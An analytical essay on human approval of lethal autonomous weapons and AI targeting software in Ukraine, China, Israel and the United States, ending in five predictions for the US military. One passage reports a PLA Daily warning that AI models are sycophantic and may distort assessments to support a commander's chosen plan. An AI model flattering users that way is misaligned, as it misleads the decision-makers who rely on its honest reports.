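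Fedorov had been defense minister for six months when President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed him in July (Livingstone 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up*). Zelenskyy had met with military leaders beforehand, according to RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Defense Minister Fedorov Sacked As Zelenskyy Continue Cabinet Shuffle*. Fedorov then accused the commander in chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, of blocking reforms and refusing to acknowledge the military's problems, according to Kostezh and Struck-Feshchenko (2026), *Dismissed Defense Minister Fedorov Accuses Syrsky of Blocking Reforms and Dividing Ukraine*. He later announced an "Army of Robots" and said he hoped a humanoid robot would kill a Russian soldier within six months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'*.

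The conflict was about strategy, political loyalty and control of the wartime system, according to Dubenko (2026), in *Zelensky’s Fedorov Ouster Raises Questions Amid 40-Day Campaign*. Many Ukrainians regarded Fedorov as a break from old-school military thinking, as Eckel wrote in *'What A Nightmare'*, but the general could have resented his reforms without objecting to autonomous drones.

Ukrainian officers also wanted weapons with more autonomy. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers, found a broad consensus among commanders that machines should replace soldiers in direct combat. The commanders wanted as much autonomy as would help them fight, but they still wanted people to decide whether to attack.

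Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine's government, told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that every branch she spoke to kept people in that role because it did not yet trust the technology. In one case, software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave the decision to a machine. Bondar called human approval a safety measure rather than an ethical one.

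A mistake could kill these officers' own troops, so the caution they expressed in the early 2025 interviews is easier to believe than a general's speech about ethics. That caution should also weaken as the software improves. By October 2026, a Ukrainian-language report by Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), was quoting delighted praise for software that could spot a target a kilometer away before the operator saw it. Welcoming a machine that finds targets is different from wanting one that attacks without permission, but the distrust of 2025 may already be fading.

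### Jamming and the last kilometer

Russian jamming gives Ukrainian commanders a strong reason to use autonomy, because an operator cannot steer a drone without a radio link. CSIS reports that AI navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the higher rates, a unit needs fewer than two drones on average for one hit, instead of five to ten. Kirichenko (2025) gives a smaller improvement, from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent, for first-person-view drones, which an operator flies through the drone's camera.

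Most of this improvement is possible while a human still chooses whom to kill. An operator can select a truck when the drone is a kilometer away and let the software follow it if the link fails. Directive 3000.09 would normally class such a drone as semi-autonomous. But the operator loses the chance to call off the attack during the last kilometer, which takes a minute at 60 kilometers an hour.

Requiring human approval makes a drone only slightly less effective when jammers cover just the area around the target. The choice gets harder when they cover the whole approach, because the jamming then starts before the operator can see a target, and a drone that needs approval is useless. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped") describes the growing use of AI guidance and explains why jamming may become a less effective defense.

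### Too few operators

Human approval also requires people, and Ukraine is short of them. The Cipher Brief reports that frontline units have 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength, and that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in one week during attacks by an elite Russian drone unit. One response is to have each person do more. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, describes how Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, has a single operator run a whole raid.

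Fedorov's plan to let operators work from anywhere in the country would save their lives while keeping human approval of attacks. But each attack would then depend on a longer chain of communications, and if the enemy could break that chain, the pressure to make weapons autonomous would return.

Even well-protected operators may not keep up with the number of targets AI finds. According to The Cipher Brief, an AI platform called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 Russian assets a week for people to validate. Spending two minutes on each would take 400 hours a week, or ten people working full time. Ukraine could find ten analysts, but they would also have to decide which assets to attack and with what.

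Ukrainian ministry rules still forbid fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stage, though the country has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. The Cipher Brief describes the Octopus interceptor as built to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception, which is hard to reconcile with those rules. The ministry may treat air defense as an exception or count an earlier approval as verification.

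Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI center, told AP (2026) in April that the aim was not "100% autonomy". In June he told Reuters, in *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), that AI might eventually become too fast for people, whose involvement would then slow decisions down. By October Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the next year, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026). Politicians and officers both wanted more autonomy but kept a requirement for human approval, and they were responding to the same shortage and the same jammers.

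### The party and the gun

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), serve the Communist Party under the rule that "the Party commands the gun". Only the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, can mobilize them. A weapon that started a fight by itself would break that rule, so the party has a political reason to keep people in charge. According to the South China Morning Post, forward units such as drones and robotic dogs are getting more freedom to fire, while people keep command authority at headquarters.

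Chinese military writers also doubt the technology. An article in the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, on New Year's Eve 2024 argued that AI works within the limits of its algorithms and often lacks originality, according to The Week (2025). It favored having people do the planning. It also said that even autonomous missile defenses typically leave the final decision to a human operator to ensure accountability, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). American Patriot batteries in automatic mode do not leave that decision to an operator.

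In 2026 PLA Daily warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to give users the answers they want. The South China Morning Post reported that such a model might distort its assessments to support a plan the commander had already chosen. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* found that PLA researchers saw bias, unreliability, poor data and political risk as serious obstacles to using AI in command.

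Party leaders and officers can therefore both favor human control but disagree about who should exercise it. If a Chinese naval drone met a foreign warship near Taiwan, party leaders might want to decide whether it fires because a mistake could start a war. The captain who launched the drone might want to decide because the software could misidentify the ship. If the leaders keep the decision, they limit the captain as well as the drone. An American president could make the same choice, so this conflict can arise whether or not leaders are elected.

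The party's desire for control can also lead it to favor machines. An analysis in War on the Rocks drew on more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026, about 57,000 of which dealt with AI, command or party control. It links Xi's purges of senior officers to the military's embrace of AI. According to the analysis, Xi does not fully trust his commanders and hopes that machines will make up for their failings. A leader who fears that a general will misread or disobey an order might prefer software that carries it out exactly. Approval by officers would then be part of the problem that Xi wants AI to solve.

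Chinese writers do not agree on how much control people need at lower levels. Most of the writers reviewed in CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* expected people to remain in command, especially of strategy, but to have only limited control of machines in tactical fighting. A 2022 PLA Daily article treated having a human in the loop as a stage on the way to having a human on the loop, according to *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022). The analyst Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that PLA writings show an "aggressive push" toward autonomous systems at operational and tactical levels, even though Xi had agreed with President Biden to keep AI from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

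This is better evidence of what the party lets officers print than of what they believe. PLA Daily is an official newspaper, China has published no full policy on the ethics of military AI, and Chinese officers often express doubts indirectly by summarizing Western research. Praise for human judgment may reflect experience with bad software, loyalty to the party or the Maoist teaching that people decide wars. The PLA also has not fought a recent war in which its officers could have learned how often the machines fail or who gets blamed when they do.

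### What seems general and what seems American

| Country | Who sets the limits | Who pays for a wrong target | Who has pushed for more autonomy or faster targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, the defense secretary and senior officers | Civilians and troops, then the commander and sometimes the president | Hegseth and his appointees, with support from some officers |
| Israel | Military leaders set the reported limits in Gaza | Mostly Palestinian civilians | Intelligence officers and the army |
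| Ukraine | The defense ministry and commanders | Ukrainian troops, and civilians near the fighting | Fedorov, commanders and manufacturers |
| China | The party leadership | Officers who displease the party, and the leadership if a mistake starts a war | Party leaders and military theorists |

All four countries publicly support human control, including those whose forces are building machines to do more of the work, so this support cannot show which officers would insist on approving an attack.

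Officers in different countries also generally seem to distrust unreliable machines when a mistake could hurt their own side. Ukrainian officers reacted to a misidentified soldier much as the American Army reacted when its Patriots shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Where mistakes hurt other people, as in Gaza, officers accepted much less checking. Speed also matters across countries. Ukraine's Octopus and the Patriot's automatic mode both let a machine fire at an incoming threat that a person might be too slow to stop.

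The quarrel between hawkish politicians and more cautious officers seems more American. It depends on leaders who win votes by promising fewer restrictions, and on officers who can appeal to Congress when they disagree with a president. It may also depend on wars being fought far from home, where generals have time to worry about winning over the local population. Israel and Ukraine have elections, but their officers had strong reasons of their own to want faster killing.

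Three countries are too few to separate these explanations. Israel and Ukraine differ from the United States both in their politics and in how close the enemy is. A general defending US territory might behave more like an Israeli general than like McChrystal in Kabul.

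## What the disagreement predicts for military AI

In Gaza and Ukraine, officers' caution seemed to depend on whom a mistake would hurt and how damaging a delay would be. If American officers are similar, their differences with hawkish politicians should matter a great deal for some uses of AI and hardly at all for others. The five predictions below, for the American armed forces, are based on the record since 1945, so only later events can test them. A reasonable deadline for judging them is the end of 2028, shortly before President Trump's term ends.

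### Automatic defenses will cause little dispute

Defenses against missiles and drones will eventually fire without a person approving each shot, and commanders and politicians will barely argue about it. Both benefit from the speed, because if a defense is too slow, the commander could lose a base and the president could have to explain the deaths. The target is also usually a machine, so an accurate shot kills nobody. The closest precedent is the Patriot's automatic mode, which Army crews used against Scud missiles in 1991.

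Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's counter-drone orders are an early test. In December 2025 he replaced about ten older memoranda with one policy for bases in the United States. According to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, base commanders may now act against drones beyond the fence line and treat unauthorized surveillance as a threat. The department left out detailed rules on when to engage so that commanders would have more flexibility. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said policies at home "must adapt".

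Hegseth's next order, published in October 2026, told officials who review requests for counter-drone equipment to treat any delay as an operational risk, according to Vincent. Hegseth also wanted tested systems to get network security approval within days or weeks instead of months. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the corrected version he issued in November. Officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, which gives reviewers a reason to approve requests they have doubts about.

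So far the orders support only half of the prediction. The secretary and the general in charge agree, and no serving commander seems to have objected in public. But the orders speed up buying and fielding, and the 2025 policy loosens a limit on the commander. Vincent describes nothing that removes the operator who decides to fire. Terrill (2026), in *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors*, reported that in October the company presented interceptors that launch as soon as a sensor detects a threat, but this is not evidence that any base uses them that way.

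Within the United States, objections may come from outside both camps. In February 2026 border officers at Fort Bliss, Texas, fired a Pentagon laser at party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartels' drones, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. Nobody had coordinated the shot with the Federal Aviation Administration, and the uproar drew in the White House and Congress. People made that mistake, but an automatic laser would also operate where most objects in the sky are harmless, as the Patriots did in 2003. In November federal agencies agreed to keep civilians safe when countering drones, according to *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026). The prediction is therefore more likely to hold for warships and overseas bases than for domestic use.

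This prediction would be wrong if commanders in a war zone insisted on approving every shot against a mass drone attack even though their weapons could fire automatically, or if political leaders banned the automatic mode against their commanders' advice.

### Targeting software will spread faster than weapons that fire alone

Decision-support software gives commanders more targets and politicians more speed. Neither has to defend a machine that kills by itself, because a person still approves each target, but that person has less time to do it. In the closest precedent, an Israeli intelligence officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name that the Lavender system produced.

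If k people approve targets and the software proposes N targets an hour, the average time for each decision, in seconds, is

t = 3,600k / N

Suppose a headquarters has ten people approving targets, and the software is wrong about 4 targets in every 100. These numbers are invented, as is the share of mistakes that people catch, but a longer check presumably catches more of them.

| Targets proposed per hour | Seconds per decision | Mistakes caught | Wrong targets approved per hour |
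|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 900 | 75% | 0.4 |
| 400 | 90 | 40% | 9.6 |
| 4,000 | 9 | 5% | 152 |

Targets increase a hundredfold, but wrong approvals increase 380-fold, even though the software is no worse and a person still approves every target. Keeping the 15-minute check at 4,000 targets an hour would take 1,000 people. The commander could instead tell the software to propose only its strongest candidates, or decide that a force with a few hundred missiles does not need 4,000 targets an hour.

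Better software would make a quick check less dangerous. If only 4 targets in every 10,000 were wrong, ten people each spending nine seconds per target would let through about 1.5 mistakes an hour. But the commander would have to know the software was that accurate, and someone would have to check a sample of targets slowly to find out.

By December 2026 the American military was much further along with targeting software than with fully autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that in March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven, the targeting system American forces used in Iran, a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's plans and budgets. In July Just Security wrote that it knew of no reports that the United States was using fully autonomous weapons offensively, though the Pentagon had not directly denied it. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s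 ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, had reported a bolder forecast, with little dispute among experts and officials that the country would have fully autonomous lethal weapons "within the next few years".

Russia may be an exception. The V2U, a Russian attack drone deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find and attack targets with no operator, and Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous. CSIS is inconsistent on whether such systems are in use, first concluding that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

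The result also depends on how "autonomous weapon" is defined. CSIS wants the definition to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons at them without further human action. Under that definition, a headquarters program could count as an autonomous weapon even if every drone it commanded was a simple one. What the approving person does is therefore a better measure of human control than whether the equipment is called autonomous.

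The prediction fails if armed drones that choose their own targets become common in American units while targeting software stalls. The claim that human approval will become less thorough fails if people keep as much time for each decision as the number of targets grows. The armed forces could test how carefully people review targets by adding known false ones to the queue and counting how many are rejected. The ordinary rejection rate would be a poor measure because it also falls when the software improves.

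### Hawkish leaders will change who decides

A president or defense secretary who wants the military to kill faster can appoint new people, reorganize offices or reassign lawyers. Ordering that machines be allowed to fire unsupervised is riskier for the leader, who could be blamed for signing the order if a machine killed the wrong people. Hawkish leaders are therefore likely to make changes like these much more often than they issue such an order. In 2017, for example, Trump gave Defense Secretary James Mattis and commanders in Afghanistan more authority, but people still chose the targets.

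Hegseth's biggest changes in 2026 fit this pattern. Besides planning the Autonomous Warfare Command, he put most drone programs under a single manager in June through the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The manager sets safety standards, decides when a system is ready for mass production, and can stop its fielding or direct changes to the services' drone budgets. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs is the only uniformed officer Hegseth named to the manager's advisory board.

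That memo moved a great deal of power over testing and money, but it did not change the limit on the weapon. The manager has no authority over how forces use drones in operations. The under secretary for policy still leads on autonomy policy but must coordinate it with the manager.

Hegseth also replaced the services' top uniformed lawyers in 2025. Under his corrected counter-drone order, completed legal reviews now reach the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. This gives the task force, whose job is to field the weapons quickly, a role in the review process, though it isn't evidence that reviews are fewer or weaker.

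*Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (Department of Defense, July 2025) came closest to loosening the limit on the weapon. In it, Hegseth let colonels and officers of equal rank test small autonomous drones, but only non-lethal ones in controlled settings.

Several published orders to use lethal autonomous weapons without supervision would refute the prediction, as would a series of waivers letting such weapons skip senior review under Directive 3000.09. Waivers could be hard for the public to detect. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists a provision requiring the secretary to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration. The provision also allows a classified annex, so Congress could learn of a waiver long before the public did.

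Even if the prediction came true, reorganization might be only a first step, and the people the leader put in charge might later give orders to the machines. Reorganization is also not unique to hawks. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks, a Democratic appointee, launched Replicator in 2023 to get thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles into service by 2026. A fair test would therefore have to compare hawkish administrations with others.

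### Commanders will resist quietly

Commanders who distrust autonomous weapons will ask for stricter tests, write tighter local rules or leave the weapons in storage rather than refuse orders to use them. Refusing a lawful order can lead to a court-martial, but asking for another month of tests is part of an officer's job, and it is hard to prove that the real motive is dislike of the weapon. The Air Force restricted a weapon in a similar way in 2003, when it left the Patriots in Iraq but barred them from firing without its permission.

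The evidence from 2026 is thin. The defense company Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones can recognize and track targets and coordinate their attacks. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack, according to Just Security. It is not publicly known whether a commander, a lawyer or the company chose to use less autonomy than the drones could offer, and Just Security adds that such restrictions often come from technical limitations. No American commander is publicly known to have refused to use an autonomous weapon, but offensive ones are reportedly not in use, so commanders have had no opportunity to refuse them.

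Hegseth has already made some quiet resistance harder. The drone manager now controls safety standards that the services might have used to delay a weapon, and officials have to report delays in counter-drone requests. Commanders can still tighten the rules of engagement for their own forces. Hegseth could limit that too by requiring them to get his permission first, as General David Petraeus required of his subordinates in Afghanistan.

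A late weapon is not proof of resistance, since poor software and a shortage of testers also cause delays. Records of how commanders use a weapon would be better evidence. Suppose the Pentagon approves a drone with two modes, one that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't, and lets commanders choose. If they almost always used the second mode when it was allowed and would help, the prediction would be wrong. It would also be wrong if several senior commanders openly refused to use the drone or resigned over it.

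### Accidents will widen the split and heavy losses will narrow it

After an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, commanders are likely to expect more such mistakes and more blame for them, while a politician who pushed for the weapon has a reason to defend it and blame the crew. The Army's generals turned against the Patriot's automatic operation after it killed allied airmen. When an enemy is jamming radio links or killing drone operators, however, waiting for approval puts the commander at a disadvantage too, so the two sides will probably disagree less. Jamming, for example, pushed Ukrainian officers toward more autonomous weapons.

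Judging by Ukraine and Gaza, friendly fire should affect commanders more than foreign civilians' deaths. It can affect an officer's views even when no machine was to blame. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine gunners confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have caught the contradiction in his information, but he would not let it make the decision in close ground combat, where a person at a window may be hanging laundry or aiming a rifle. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, which fits the prediction about defenses.

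His story could support the opposite view, because a well-trained person with good communications and air support still chose the wrong target. Deciding between the two views requires comparative error rates, which one firefight can't provide.

Senior officers already expect the conditions that would narrow the disagreement. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said American formations must assume they will be "hunted by autonomous systems, jammed across the spectrum" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). Heavy losses also give commanders more reason to avoid risking crews. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the search for its two crew members involved 155 aircraft, according to CSIS. That is a good reason to send an autonomous drone, though a remotely piloted one would also keep the crew out of danger.

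No accident with an offensive American autonomous weapon was publicly known by December 2026, so the first half of the prediction was untested. The strike on the school in Minab was a poor test because people were still approving attacks. Senator Ruben Gallego's warning about friendly fire suggests that an accident might turn Congress against a weapon as quickly as one turned the commanders.

The prediction would be wrong if political leaders restricted an autonomous weapon after a friendly-fire accident while commanders fought to keep it. It would also be wrong if commanders under heavy jamming still demanded approval for each attack after their political leaders had dropped that requirement. A major war would probably involve both jamming and accidents, and the prediction does not establish which would matter more. Ukraine compromised by letting software steer the drone after a person had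 picked the target.

### Other explanations for what armed forces adopt

Some of these predictions could come true for reasons unrelated to any disagreement between commanders and hawks.

One possibility is that money and service culture will shape how the services treat autonomous weapons, regardless of what anyone thinks about human approval. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the administration then requested about $54 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, roughly 240 times as much. If Congress provides even a fraction of that, the services will have a strong reason to favor drones. *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) reports that two days after Hegseth announced his new command, the Army was creating its own autonomy command. The services are also building separate command software, even though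 the Pentagon has chosen Maven as the backbone for all of them.

Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the 2023 directive, offered another explanation in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organization must change to use it. Targeting software fits into an existing headquarters and the people there keep their jobs, while a force built around autonomous drones needs new units, careers and doctrine. The theory therefore also predicts that the software will spread first, even if commanders' caution and politicians' fear of blame have no effect.

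It fits Ukraine well too. The country's battle-management software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers, and Ukrainians added functions as troops needed them. They had less old equipment to connect and fewer established offices that might object. The Pentagon has the money but finds the reorganization harder. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Bajak in 2023 that the department was still "struggling to adopt" the previous round of advances in machine learning.

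Perhaps autonomous weapons are rare simply because they don't work well enough. A drone that loses its link has to navigate without GPS, find the right target among similar objects and choose how to attack it. If reliability is the real obstacle, officers' objections should fade soon after a weapon passes realistic tests.

Competition with China could also drive adoption whoever is in charge. Hicks presented Replicator as a way to keep pace with China, and Hegseth has argued for speed on similar grounds, so the pressure has lasted through a change of party. But competition with China alone can't explain why a force would adopt targeting software quickly but still keep a person approving the targets.

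The explanations are easiest to tell apart when most of the usual obstacles are gone. Suppose an attack drone has passed its tests, Congress has paid for it, and the enemy isn't jamming its link.

| Explanation | What should happen to human approval |
|---|---|
| Commanders' caution | Many commanders keep it, even where the rules let them drop it |
| Service budgets and culture | It depends on whether the drone threatens the service's favored weapons and careers |
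| Adoption capacity | Units that have already reorganized around drones drop it first |
| Technical reliability | It ends soon after the tests |
| Competition with China | It ends when Chinese forces seem to be gaining an advantage by dropping it |

The disagreement between commanders and hawks adds least to the first two predictions. Shared danger explains automatic defenses, and the capacity to adopt software explains its spread at least as well as blame does. The disagreement matters more for the predictions about reorganization and quiet resistance, which concern how people get their way inside the Pentagon. Reliability could explain much of the fifth prediction, because an accident is also evidence about whether a weapon works.

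### Can officers' caution last?

Even if commanders are now more careful than hawkish politicians about autonomous weapons, the president can replace them. Trump will choose the first head of the Autonomous Warfare Command, and combatant commanders usually serve only a few years. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each year (an invented figure) that someone willing to drop human approval takes over a command. The chance that the command still requires human approval after five years is then 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

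A successor may be just as careful, as Petraeus was in Afghanistan, because the job brings the same responsibility for mistakes. But a president who has studied that example could pick an officer whose views are already known, or change the job's incentives by punishing delay more than error.

Officers can also change their minds without pressure from politicians. A commander who insists on human approval because the software is unreliable should stop insisting when it improves, and one whose troops are dying under jamming may stop sooner. Dropping the requirement may be the right decision if the weapon makes fewer mistakes than its operator.

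Finally, officers must obey lawful orders, so a commander would have little legal ground for refusing to send a drone that had passed its legal review and its tests.

Congress could make human approval less dependent on officers' views. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the Senate's defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). But the nine-second check in the example above might satisfy the law unless lawmakers also specified what information a person must have and how much time to study it.
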